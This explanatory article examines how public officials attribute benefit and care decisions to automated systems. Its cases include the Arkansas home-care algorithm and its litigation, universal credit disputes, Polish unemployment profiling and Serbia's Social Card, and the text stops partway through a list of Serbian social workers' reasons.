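# "Computer says no": frontline officials who attribute decisions to the system

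## Frontline officials, automated decisions and the phrase "computer says no"

"Computer says no" is a British catchphrase for a refusal that a member of staff attributes to a computer and will not question. In public administration, it describes an encounter in which a frontline official tells a claimant that a decision came from an automated decision system. Frontline officials are public employees or contractors who deal with claimants in person, by phone or in writing, such as caseworkers, assessors and benefit clerks. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. The official often adds that frontline staff cannot explain or change the result. Nurses in Arkansas, for instance, told disabled people that the computer had set their hours of home care.

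Whether such a statement is true depends on how an agency divides work between staff and software, and that division has changed a good deal since the 1960s.

### Discretion at the front desk

The standard account of frontline work, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* by the American political scientist Lipsky (1980), predates most of the software. Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning room to choose between outcomes in a case. He included teachers, police officers and judges as well as welfare staff.

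Lipsky's argument begins with scarcity, since frontline workers have more cases than anyone can handle properly. A legal services lawyer might represent 80 to 100 clients while actively working for a dozen, and an observer at one court saw it dispose of 72 per cent of its cases in a minute or less. Hiring more staff does not solve the problem, because demand for a public service tends to rise to meet the supply. Detailed rules do not fully determine decisions either. The regulations in most welfare departments were encyclopedic and constantly changing, so staff could apply them only selectively. Workers therefore invent shortcuts to manage their caseloads. Over thousands of cases, these shortcuts determine who gets what, and in Lipsky's words they "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

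A housing case from Boston illustrates how hard this discretion can be to remove. In 1968 the city's housing authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, adopted a rule that offered applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. The authority meant the rule to take the choice away from its staff. Some staff wanted to keep favouring elderly poor whites, who had traditionally filled the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, read the exceptions very liberally and, in an office where files often went missing, located the files of the people they wanted to help.

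Lipsky expected frontline officials to keep their discretion. He argued that much of their work is too complicated to reduce to a programme, that the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality, and that society was not prepared to hand decisions about people over to "machines and programmed formats". His forecast was becoming outdated in one part of the Dutch government when the book appeared.

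### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed the Dutch student grants office through three stages of automation. At first it was a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials made the decisions. They knew many of the applicants, estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts, and gave women smaller grants, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could pay for the course. The main check on these decisions was that superiors had to approve them.

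Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each time the office automated a step, it had to standardise the step before, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s, officials still formally assessed each application, but in practice they could do little more than press a button to accept or reject the computer's result. A new student finance law completed the change in 1986. Form processors replaced the grants officers and typed in what students had written, and the computer made and printed the decision. A person assessed the case only if the student objected.

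Bovens and Zouridis's term "screen-level bureaucracy" covers two different jobs. One official may still reject what the computer proposes, while another only enters data and gets no proposal to reject. The difference matters to anyone asking whether "the computer decided".

Staff at the screen level kept some discretion, mostly in how they entered data. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, point out that staff could still interpret the form and adjust what they entered to get the outcome they wanted. Staff could also trust the system too much. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found most errors where an expert system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the screen level may be the worst of the three arrangements.

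In a system-level bureaucracy, applicants and other agencies supply the data directly and software fully handles routine cases. Some of the remaining staff design the systems or manage production. Others deal with the public as information officers, help desk workers or lawyers who handle objections. The person a claimant reaches by phone has therefore usually had no part in the decision. Dutch traffic fines have been moving toward this model since 1990. A camera photographs the number plate and a computer issues the fine, with a penalty notice that at first omitted the collection agency's phone number. No official looks at the case unless the driver appeals.

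By the mid-2010s, two of the largest Dutch schemes were mostly automated. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77 per cent of child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. The software also determined which cases were left to civil servants. For child benefit, these were cases with a foreign element, missing data or a fraud tag. For tax, they were returns flagged by a set of fraud risk rules.

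Automation has advantages over a frontline official's judgment because it applies the same criteria to everybody, and quickly. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) found that automated decisions were common and in most cases improved efficiency and legal certainty, although errors could have major consequences for individuals.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion at the system level moves to the designers rather than disappearing, because they must decide what a vague term in a statute means before they can code it. The designers of the student finance system coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. These designers never meet a claimant, and Bovens and Zouridis ask to whom they are accountable, meaning who can make them justify their choices, judge those choices and impose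 consequences.

The theory is explicitly limited to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed law, and does not cover policing, social work, schools or courts. There is also some dispute about whether discretion left the front line. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that operational staff in system-level agencies kept some freedom of interpretation and that the technology concealed it. An official who reports having no choice may be describing what the manual says rather than how the work is done.

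### Rules, matched records and scores

Automated decision systems include rule engines, data matching and statistical scores. A rule engine applies coded conditions and arithmetic to the facts of a case, for example by paying the next rate when a child turns six. Data matching links or compares records from different bodies, either to fill in a form or to find discrepancies. Dutch agencies, for example, could ask a national bureau to link their files and pass on for investigation any cases with a heightened risk. A statistical score uses patterns in past cases to estimate the likelihood of something such as fraud or an unpaid debt. An official or a further rule then acts on the resulting number or flag.

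Agencies combine different kinds of automation. At the Dutch tax office, data from employers and benefit agencies filled in the return, rules calculated the tax, and separate risk rules picked out the returns that an official should check. The office had announced that data analysis would eventually replace those risk rules.

Many of the systems behind "computer says no" apply simple rules and don't use AI. Zouridis and colleagues repeat Jon Bing's remark that Norway fully automated a legal decision on housing aid with a system so conventional that nobody would call it artificial intelligence. Simple rules can still become unreadable. Both Dutch schemes ran on old software that people had been adding to for years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

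### A universal credit decision, from data to appeal

Universal credit is a British benefit that combines six earlier ones in a single monthly payment. Suppose a couple receives less than expected because the system has the wrong figure for their wages.

The couple enter their rent, children and childcare costs in an online account, but not their wages, which their employers report to HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. Its computers pass the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefit, so no official there needs to type anything.

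Software then calculates the payment. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), a study for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, gives a mock-up of a statement for such a couple. Their entitlement for the month is £2,939.89 before the deduction for earnings. The first £344 of take-home pay is ignored, and every further pound reduces the payment by 55 pence. On joint pay of £4,772.25, the deduction is 0.55 × (£4,772.25 − £344), or £2,435.54, which leaves £504.35. The calculation is simple, but if a report overstated the couple's pay by about £917, they would receive nothing.

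The couple learn the result from a monthly statement on a page of their account. Other decisions arrive as PDF letters behind a link in the "journal", a running log of messages between claimant and officials. Case law requires officials to make a formal decision on any award. Yet *Computer says 'No!'* (Howes and Jones, 2019), an earlier report for the same charity, found that the statement used the word "decision" only in a closing section on what to do if something seemed wrong. The report's sample statement showed a housing payment £77.50 below the rent and gave no reason. The 2023 mock-up gives a reason for such a gap, so the department seems to have improved on this point.

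The couple can question an official in the journal or ring the helpline, and somebody may tell them that the computer made the decision. According to Howes and Jones, helpline staff did not have access to a full calculation of the award. Claimants also have a right to written reasons, within 14 days where practicable, and to a decision about the wage figure if they dispute it. That decision may reach them as a typed message. In an example mocked up by Mears and Howes, an official has checked the feed from the tax authority, repeats the figure in use, and adds that the amount the claimant had in mind will count in the next month's assessment. Such messages do not include a statement of appeal rights.

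If the answer does not satisfy them, the couple can ask the department to look at the decision again, which is called mandatory reconsideration. They usually have one month to ask, and the department can extend that to 13 months for a good reason. The department has no fixed deadline for its reply. The disputes chapter of Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023) describes case managers who appear able to change an award from the current month onwards but must refer earlier months to a colleague called a "decision maker". Case managers can also override the system's calculation and enter a different amount. Some overrides last only one month, so the case manager has to set a reminder to repeat them. If the department has refused a claim outright, it freezes the journal, and the claimant must request reconsideration by phone or post.

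If the reconsideration is unsuccessful, the couple can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department. Before 2013 they could have appealed directly. A higher tribunal held in 2020 that they still can if the department didn't mention mandatory reconsideration in its notice.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "computer says no" became an idiom in 2004 through the BBC sketch show *Little Britain*, in which David Walliams played a bank worker who typed in each customer's reasonable request and answered with those words. Versions of the phrase had appeared earlier. *Our Time*, a film library record from UMass Amherst, lists a 1970 East German short under the title *Der Computer sagt: Nein*, about a Moscow expert and a counterpart from Berlin who find common ground. The American police series *Hill Street Blues* used a version in 1981. Sutherland (2026), in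 *The 'airport effect' that's ruining modern life*, compares the phrase to "jobsworth", an older British word for an employee who insists on petty rules.

Örebro University's *The computer says no!* describes one of the sketches, in which a girl arrives at a hospital to have her tonsils out and the receptionist insists that she has come for a hip replacement. The computer holds a wrong booking but has not decided anything, and the receptionist will not correct the booking even though everyone present can see that it is wrong.

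Researchers have also used the phrase for cases where software does make the decision. The Örebro project studied automated case handling at Swedish public bodies, including the Transport Agency and two municipalities. Zouridis and colleagues open their chapter with the phrase and Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, about a carpenter with a heart condition who gets lost in online benefit forms. Campaigners used the phrase too. Child Poverty Action Group's *Computer says 'No!'*, which followed the report by Howes and Jones, covers the problems claimants meet when they challenge a universal credit decision.

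*Little Britain* mocks an employee who could help but does not bother, whereas the campaigners Howes and Jones blame a department whose own helpline staff cannot see how it reached the figure. Both kinds of official may use the same words to a claimant. Lipsky described unhelpful workers who cited the law rather than a computer, telling clients "It's the law" when they could have made an exception.

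## What officials claim when they say the computer decided

An official who tells a claimant that the computer decided may be making up to four claims:

1. The system produced this result.
2. I cannot explain it.
3. I cannot change it.
4. So I am not the one to answer for it.

Officials rarely state these claims explicitly, and a claimant probably hears all of them at once, but they depend on different facts. The division of work between staff and software determines only whether the first is true. Whether the official can explain the result depends on what the agency has told its staff, and whether the official can change it depends on the software's permissions and the law.

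The conclusion about answering for the decision does not follow from the other claims. To "answer for" a decision can mean taking the blame for it or responding to the person who asks about it. An official who had no control over a result has a good defence against blame, but can still check that the file is correct, tell the claimant who reviews decisions and by what date to apply, and report a result that looks wrong. None of this requires understanding the software or having the power to overrule it.

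An agency owes a claimant an answer even if it employs no one who can explain the decision. A nurse at such an agency has no one to send the claimant to, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a gap that her managers left. The duty then falls on the managers.

Officials can also use the same words for different purposes. Suppose a nurse tells a man that the computer has set his care at 32 hours a week. She is giving an accurate report if the software did set the hours and she recorded his answers correctly. She is making an excuse if the hours fell because she typed a wrong answer. She is refusing to help if she could check the entry or pass on his complaint and will not. She is making a referral if she goes on to tell him how to appeal, or who can take him through the calculation. An accurate report can also be a refusal if she offers it as the end of the conversation, so a listener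 cannot tell from the sentence alone which of these she is doing.

Arkansas's home care programme is an unusually good test of all four claims, because years of lawsuits revealed how its system worked and who understood it.

### From a nurse's judgement to an algorithm

ARChoices is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It pays for help with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating, so that elderly and physically disabled people can stay out of nursing homes. The Arkansas Department of Human Services created it in January 2016 by merging two older programmes, and it served about 8,800 people in 2018.

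In the older programmes, a state nurse visited each claimant and set the weekly hours. *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide for claimants from Legal Aid of Arkansas, describes how the nurse's role shrank. Until 2013 she asked about 30 questions and then set the hours. In 2013 the department gave her ArPath, an electronic assessment with more than 280 questions, but she still chose the hours. From 2016 she asked the same questions, but an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, set the hours.

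The nurse recorded diagnoses, treatments and symptoms, and scored how much help a person needed with tasks such as eating or using the toilet, generally from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The software ran about 60 of these items through a kind of flowchart, which placed the claimant in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours of care. Most people received fewer than 40 hours a week, whereas the old limits had been 48 in practice for elderly people and 56 for younger disabled people. The new programme allowed up to 81 hours, but nobody had qualified for that many by September 2016.

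Some people lost dozens of hours a month because they scored three ("limited assistance") instead of four ("extensive assistance") on one of a handful of items.

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and cannot use her hands for most tasks. After she moved to Arkansas in 2008, a nurse allotted her 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. An aide came three times a day and on the last visit put her to bed, where she stayed in the same position for 11 hours. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a laptop and told her that she would get 32 hours, a cut of 43 per cent, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs recalled in The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) that when she protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me". After the cut, she had to time her trips to the toilet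 and put off baths.

Kevin De Liban, the claimants' Legal Aid attorney, heard similar reports from others. "The nurses said, 'It's not me; it's the computer,'" he told a journalist.

A departmental review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said a substantial share had gained hours, but according to Legal Aid the department provided no data on how large the gains or losses were.

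State officials argued that the old system left room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and that the new assessment was much more objective. Claimants replied that the state had no evidence of such bias in Arkansas. The worry is still reasonable in general, as the Boston housing staff showed in the 1960s when they went looking for their favourites' files. State officials also said that the merger had let them clear a waiting list of 554 people.

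Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the algorithm, also defended it as fair. He is president of interRAI, a non-profit network of researchers, and nearly half of US states use its assessment tools. Fries told The Guardian that the algorithm divides whatever care the state will pay for, in the proportions he considers most equitable, and does not work out how many hours a person needs. "We're not saying that the size of the pie is correct," he added.

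### Whether the computer produced the hours

The nurses were right that the software produced the number, but it worked from what they typed. De Liban kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities", and some of them began with the assessor. One assessor recorded that a claimant had no foot problems because the claimant was an amputee. A nurse who had misrecorded an answer could not accurately say "It's not me". De Liban also says that the same people received wildly different scores at different assessments although their condition had not changed. Fries says that studies suggest this rarely happens. If De Liban is right, the algorithm mostly moved the nurses' discretion from the hours to the scores, where neither the nurse nor the claimant could easily see its effect.

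Other people had also made choices. The department assigned hours to each group and, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. Fries's algorithm set only the proportions between groups, so the state had to decide the level of care, and it could have given Dobbs's group more hours. A contractor, the Center for Information Management, then made mistakes when it turned the flowchart into working software.

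Officials who say "the computer decided" describe the last step correctly but leave out the people who scored the answers, chose the hours and wrote the code.

### Whether anyone could explain the hours

At first, claimants knew only that there was a new computer system. The algorithm came to light after De Liban filed a federal lawsuit in 2016. Legal Aid reports that the nurses did not know how it worked. It also reports that Craig Cloud, the director of the division in charge, and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and could not explain it. They did not know of anyone in the department who could.

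This summary of the testimony comes from the lawyers on the other side, but an episode at the trial that October supports it. The state had cut the hours of one plaintiff, an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. Fries had come to court to explain the algorithm, and De Liban asked whether he could work out the right group from a person's assessment himself. Fries did so for Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the department had been using the wrong calculation and would restore her hours.

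The contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. Fries later reported to the state that the omission had harmed about 19 per cent of beneficiaries. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version, and he called the choice between that version and the more widely used one "very, very marginal". In his report, though, he rated the more widely used version a slightly better match for Arkansas.

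The software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, and nobody seriously disputed that fault. It gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Douglas Zimmer, the contractor's president, called it "an error on our part".

So only someone a claimant would never meet could explain the hours. The algorithm fills between 16 and 20 printed pages, and its designer, Fries, could apply it by hand. He accepts that most people cannot follow it and does not see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said, arguing that people must at some point trust the experts who worked out a sensible method. But trusting Fries's design would not have helped Jacobs, because the department was running a version he had not expected, and nobody there had noticed.

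A nurse could perhaps have given a partial explanation by going through the answers in the 18-page assessment report that the department sent each claimant. But without knowing which 60 or so items counted, neither of them could have worked out which answer had reduced the claimant's hours. After the federal ruling, the state began to list the items that had changed since the previous year, which was an improvement.

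### Whether anyone could change the hours

Under the Arkansas Administrative Code's *Rule 016.06.15-021*, which introduced ARChoices, the state nurse "will determine the number of hours of attendant care services" that a participant needs. The passage on attendant care limits uses RUGs only to set the 81-hour maximum. A claimant who looked up the rule would have had good reason to disbelieve a nurse who said she had no control over the hours.

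In practice she was telling the truth about the hours. Legal Aid and the department agree that the algorithm set them from 2016. But she entered the answers it used, so she could correct a wrong one, and the rule allowed a new assessment whenever the nurse thought it appropriate. Correcting an answer would have helped someone whose amputation had been recorded as an absence of foot problems, but not someone whose cerebral palsy had been recorded correctly, because that mistake was in the code.

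Claimants could also appeal to a hearing officer, but few succeeded. De Liban said that at one point nine of 196 appellants (about 5 per cent) had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. State legislator Jack Ladyman gave a different total at a hearing in September 2018, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported as 281 appeals over two years, also with nine successes (about 3 per cent).

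Thomas Nichols, an attorney with the advocacy group Disability Rights Arkansas, told the same hearing that claimants could win only by showing that the department had given inadequate notice of the cut or that a nurse had recorded answers wrongly. Doctors and nurses had testified that some people were likely to die without more hours, and those people had still lost. By his account, a hearing officer could correct the paperwork or the inputs but would not question the resulting number of hours.

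A low success rate does not by itself show that the hours were wrong, since weak appeals fail too. In Arkansas, however, hundreds of people had incorrect results because of a coding fault that the department had not found. Any of them who appealed would have had to prove a mistake that nobody at the hearing knew about. In later internal emails about the fault, some officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a fault that the department had missed. One official eventually wrote that compensating those affected "feels like the right thing to do".

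By 2018 the department was saying that it could not change the method either. A state judge had barred the algorithm that May, and Legal Aid argued that nurses could go back to setting the hours. The department asked the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees Medicaid, whether this was allowed. The federal government paid about 70 per cent of the programme's cost. George Failla, an official at the agency, replied in June that it had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", so the state could not let nurses set the hours.

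De Liban told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that Failla had been answering a "very short and slanted" letter and might not have known all the facts. He said that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that before 2016 Arkansas had combined an electronic assessment with the nurses' discretion.

Failla's email is good evidence that a nurse could not lawfully have restored Dobbs's hours on her own judgement in the summer of 2018, but weaker evidence that the department had been powerless all along. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says that federal approval of ARChoices rested on an understanding that the state would start using an objective tool. That understanding did not rule out every safeguard. Fries says he advises states to leave staff some room to adjust results, and either to exempt people already in a programme or to phase in the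 change. He says Arkansas ignored this advice, and he called what it did "really stupid". In September 2018 Mark White, a deputy director, said the department was considering more flexibility in the system that would replace RUGs, subject to federal approval.

### Who had to answer for them

The claimants eventually got answers by suing in federal court. Their lawsuit named Cindy Gillespie, the department's director, rather than the nurses who had carried out the assessments.

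In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, Judge D. P. Marshall Jr. ruled for Jacobs on her claims about notice and issued an injunction to correct the problem. But he rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning standards a claimant could find out. The court had already declined that July to stop the state from using the ArPath assessment. The department could therefore keep the algorithm if it gave people proper notice of cuts. Dobbs's hours went up after the ruling and down again once the department had changed its notices. The department restored them a second time while she was appealing.

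The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reported that the judge awarded Legal Aid half of the $151,560 it requested in legal fees, partly because it had not won every claim.

Seven claimants sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that the department had not properly told the public about the algorithm before adopting it. In February, Judge Wendell Griffen issued a temporary order that stopped the department from reassessing them and cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, the same proportion that Dobbs had lost.

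On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled in the claimants' favour and barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Within days the department obtained an emergency rule so it could keep using the algorithm. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in dissent that the department had not indicated that it asked the federal agency about other methods before turning to the emergency rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

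The ban also harmed people. The department said it had no approved way to set hours, and by the end of August 2018 it had given no hours to 1,869 new enrollees. Another 2,411 people were overdue for reassessment. White told legislators that in "several instances" people had gone into institutions while they waited. Legal Aid blamed the department for refusing to let nurses decide, and the department blamed the lack of federal approval.

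The judges decided these cases on the issue of notice, and neither found that 32 hours was the wrong amount for someone like Dobbs. The rulings still bear directly on the fourth claim. Marshall left the department free to use the software but held it to its duty to notify Jacobs properly, so an agency can lawfully let a computer set the hours and still be accountable to the person who loses them.

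In January 2019 the department replaced RUGs with another algorithmic assessment, carried out by a contractor's nurses. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the new system found 30 per cent of people ineligible. In a later lawsuit, three claimants sought damages from Gillespie and several other senior officials personally, over poor notices and care that stopped while appeals were pending. Their complaint, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas summarised it in *Elder v. Gillespie et al*, alleged that the department had programmed its computers to cut benefits no later than the tenth day after it sent a notice, so staff had to intervene manually to keep care going for anyone who had appealed in time.

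In December 2022, a federal appeals court refused the officials' request for immunity at that early stage, according to Midpage's case summary, *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie*. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process and notices. The case was about procedure rather than the algorithm, and a settlement is not a finding of fault. But the claimants were able to pursue named officials in court over something a computer did automatically.

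The nurses' "It's not me" was mostly fair as a denial of blame. They had not chosen the algorithm or the hours, and their own director could not have explained the result. But for someone about to lose almost half of her care, the answer was incomplete unless the nurse also explained how to appeal. A claimant who appealed within ten days of the notice was entitled to keep the old hours until the hearing. Dobbs and De Liban each quote only one sentence, so it is unclear whether the nurses were refusing to help or about to make a referral.

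### Who reports the words

Both quotations come from the claimants' side, and neither account includes a nurse's version of the conversation. Dobbs was recalling a conversation from about five years earlier that had upset her badly. De Liban was passing on what nurses had said, during a lawsuit against their employer. Evidence on "computer says no" is typically one-sided in this way because officials seldom report having said it.

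Some nurses very likely said something like this. The two accounts agree, and the department confirmed that the algorithm had replaced the nurses' discretion, so a nurse who blamed the computer would have been accurately describing how decisions were made.

The testimony shows that some nurses in Arkansas attributed decisions to the computer, but not how common this was. Estimating that would require recordings of assessments, or a survey of nurses and claimants that did not start with a lawyer's clients. About 175 people had contacted Legal Aid by September 2018, out of roughly 4,000 whose hours had fallen by May 2016, and those who called were likely to be the ones with the largest cuts or the worst explanations. A nurse who went through the report with a claimant would not have prompted a complaint, and neither would most of the visits that ended in more hours.

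The same limit applies to a newer dispute in Nebraska. On 8 May, Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026) announced a lawsuit over another interRAI assessment, which the state uses for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. The plaintiff, Nicholas Bessey, had received a high level of care for 14 years. After an assessment with the new system, the state decided to cut his funding by 35 per cent, although his lawyers say his condition had not improved.

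The complaint closely resembles the Arkansas cases. Bessey's lawyers allege that the state did not explain the cut and relied on secret criteria that it had never properly adopted as rules. Idaho had earlier withheld its care budget formula, calling it a trade secret. De Liban, who now runs the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, is backing the Nebraska suit. Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program, another backer, rejected the idea that an agency can "evade their responsibilities through the use of an algorithm".

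These are one side's allegations about what Nebraska failed to explain. The announcement does not quote anything an assessor or caseworker told Bessey or his sister, who is his guardian, so the lawsuit is evidence of a dispute about explanation and notice, but not of another official saying that the computer decided.

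## Whether staff could change the outcome in practice

An Arkansas nurse could correct an answer on the assessment but could not change the resulting hours. Other agencies set different limits on what staff can change, so the claim "I can't change it" needs checking against each system.

Whether staff can change an outcome depends on the software, their managers and their own knowledge. The software may give officials no way to override its output, that is, to replace the system's result with a different one. Managers can forbid overrides, demand a written reason for each one or penalise staff who make them. Officials may also not know how to override a result, for example because they have never seen the correction screen.

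Research on human oversight of algorithms has begun to treat these limits as seriously as the psychology of officials. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as the work of someone with the competence and authority to change an output. *How context matters* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly examined why people trust computers too much. Its study of Polish employment offices found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also determine whether staff can oversee a system.

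Suppose a clerk sees a wrong wage figure on the screen while the claimant holds up the correct payslip. The clerk might say any of the following:

- "I cannot." The screen has no field for a different figure, or it has one and the clerk doesn't know how to use it. If the problem is know-how, a colleague at the next desk may be able to help.
- "I may not." The screen would accept the right figure, but a manager has told staff to leave the figures alone.
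- "I would have to justify it." The clerk can make the change, at the price of writing an explanation and perhaps defending it later.
- "Nobody can." No one in the agency has a way to change this result. A clerk is seldom in a position to know this, and it usually means that nobody can until someone more senior orders a change to the software or the rules.

A claimant should ask for a colleague if the official says "I cannot" and for the manager if she says "I may not." Separately, an official may have the legal power to decide but no way to use it in the software.

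### Steering the result in Ontario

Caseworkers at Ontario Works, the Canadian province's social assistance programme, use software that determines who is eligible and what they receive. In *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Jennifer Raso used interviews with caseworkers to study how they made decisions with the software. She found that they influenced its results through the information they entered, as screen-level officials in the Netherlands had done decades earlier.

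The United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty described the same behaviour in Ontario. Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) quotes his report, which counted 1,132 errors in eligibility decisions or payments under the new system. He wrote that, according to reports, caseworkers had turned to "subterfuge" so that claimants would get fair treatment.

It would have been false for these caseworkers to say "there is nothing I can do". It may still have been true that they were not allowed to change the outcome, since people do not resort to subterfuge when they have an open way to correct a mistake. Steering also depends on a caseworker knowing which entry to change and being willing to take the risk, so two claimants with identical problems could get different results depending on who handled their files. The one who was refused could not find out why.

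Interviews are a good way to discover this kind of workaround, since an entry made to steer the software looks like any other in the records. But interviews cannot show how common the workaround was, because staff who bend the rules may be keen to talk about it or may keep quiet, and either would distort an estimate.

### Poland's employment offices

Poland has the kind of figures that Ontario lacks. In 2014 its public employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles" by their supposed employment potential. The second profile gave access to the widest range of help. The third, assigned to about a third of the unemployed, excluded people from all the regular programmes and left them only special ones, which hardly existed. Nobody could appeal against a profile, so the best hope for someone wrongly placed in the third was a counsellor willing to change it.

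Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool had 24 questions, each with a fixed set of answers that carried points. The software filled in eight of them, such as age, education and length of unemployment, from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the person and ticked the answers to the other 16. The software then added up the points and proposed a profile.

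The counsellor could then choose a different profile. Ministry figures from 2015 show that counsellors did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, later put the share below 4 per cent.

The option to override existed in practice as well as on paper. The same ministry figures show that 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half of them knew how to do it and had found that the software let them.

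The two figures are more compatible than they first appear. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. A counsellor who profiled that many people once each and changed 0.58 per cent of the results would have made between one and two changes. This calculation is rough, because caseloads varied and some people were profiled more than once, but it suggests that ordinary counsellors each overrode a result once or twice, rather than a few counsellors doing so often.

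Staff may rarely override a tool because they lack the power to do so, but there are other possible explanations. They might mostly agree with its results, disagree but decide that a change is not worth the trouble, or arrange the result they want before the software produces it. The override rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but other evidence from Poland helps.

There is good evidence that changing a profile was a nuisance. Counsellors had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect afterwards, and the software displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted no more than four minutes, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the counsellor's 16 questions. Even a few sentences of justification would have lengthened such an interview considerably. An honest counsellor would therefore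 have said "I would have to justify changing it", and many presumably left the profile as it was.

Counsellors also appear to have used their judgement earlier, when they filled in the answers. One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's main problem was having no address, because employers did not want to hire people without one. If the problem was hygiene, she ticked a lack of job-seeking skills. Others asked further questions until they reached an answer that was on the list. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

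Staff in Ontario bent the system to help people, but a counsellor in Poland could use the same freedom to shut someone out of nearly all support. In its training materials, the Polish ministry encouraged overrides based on suspicion, telling staff that they could change the result if a person's attitude did not seem to match the answers given. It also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from the people they were interviewing, who could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked for them.

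We do not know how often counsellors agreed with the tool. The digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation (2016) argued that the tool's default criteria led to discrimination, and if so, staff let many bad results stand. But a counsellor with four minutes and no programmes to offer might not have formed a view on whether a profile was right.

Counsellors also had no influence over the formula, which mattered far more than individual overrides. In a 2025 study of the tool's design, Mazur and her co-authors found that the ministry had adjusted the scoring to produce proportions fixed in advance, with 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the others. The ministry later changed the targets to 70 and 15 per cent, which it estimated would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. It could do this without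 explaining anything to them, although a counsellor had to explain herself to move even one person to another profile. The government withdrew the tool in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on data protection grounds.

### Serbia's Social Card

In Poland, the ministry and the counsellors agreed that counsellors could override the system. In Serbia, the ministry insists that its staff are free to decide, but many of them say they are not.

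The Social Card registry, which came into use in March 2022, gathers data from the tax authority, the interior ministry, the land registry and other bodies about people on social assistance. When the data appear to conflict with the conditions for assistance, the software sends a red, yellow or green notification, depending on urgency, to a social worker at the local Centre for Social Work. The social worker is supposed to investigate and decide.

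Jelena, a single mother in Belgrade, had worked for four days over two months and earned 6,000 dinars (about 51 euros). The tax authority's data showed 150,000. She brought the centre a record from the state social insurance register confirming the smaller figure, but still lost her assistance. She said the staff told her they "can't do anything, it's the computer that says it".

Jelena's case is a nearly ideal test of an official's power, because she had an official document that contradicted the registry. A social worker with real authority to decide could have compared the two records and continued the payments.

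Most of the 21 recipients Amnesty International interviewed said that social workers attributed decisions to the new system, often saying "it's the new system from Belgrade that decided". All 21 had lost their assistance, so their accounts don't show how social workers treated people whose problems they sorted out. This evidence is less one-sided than the Arkansas accounts because Amnesty International also spoke to social workers, although it formally interviewed only four.

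The social workers gave different reasons for not overriding a notification:

- Some said that the software made it impossible.
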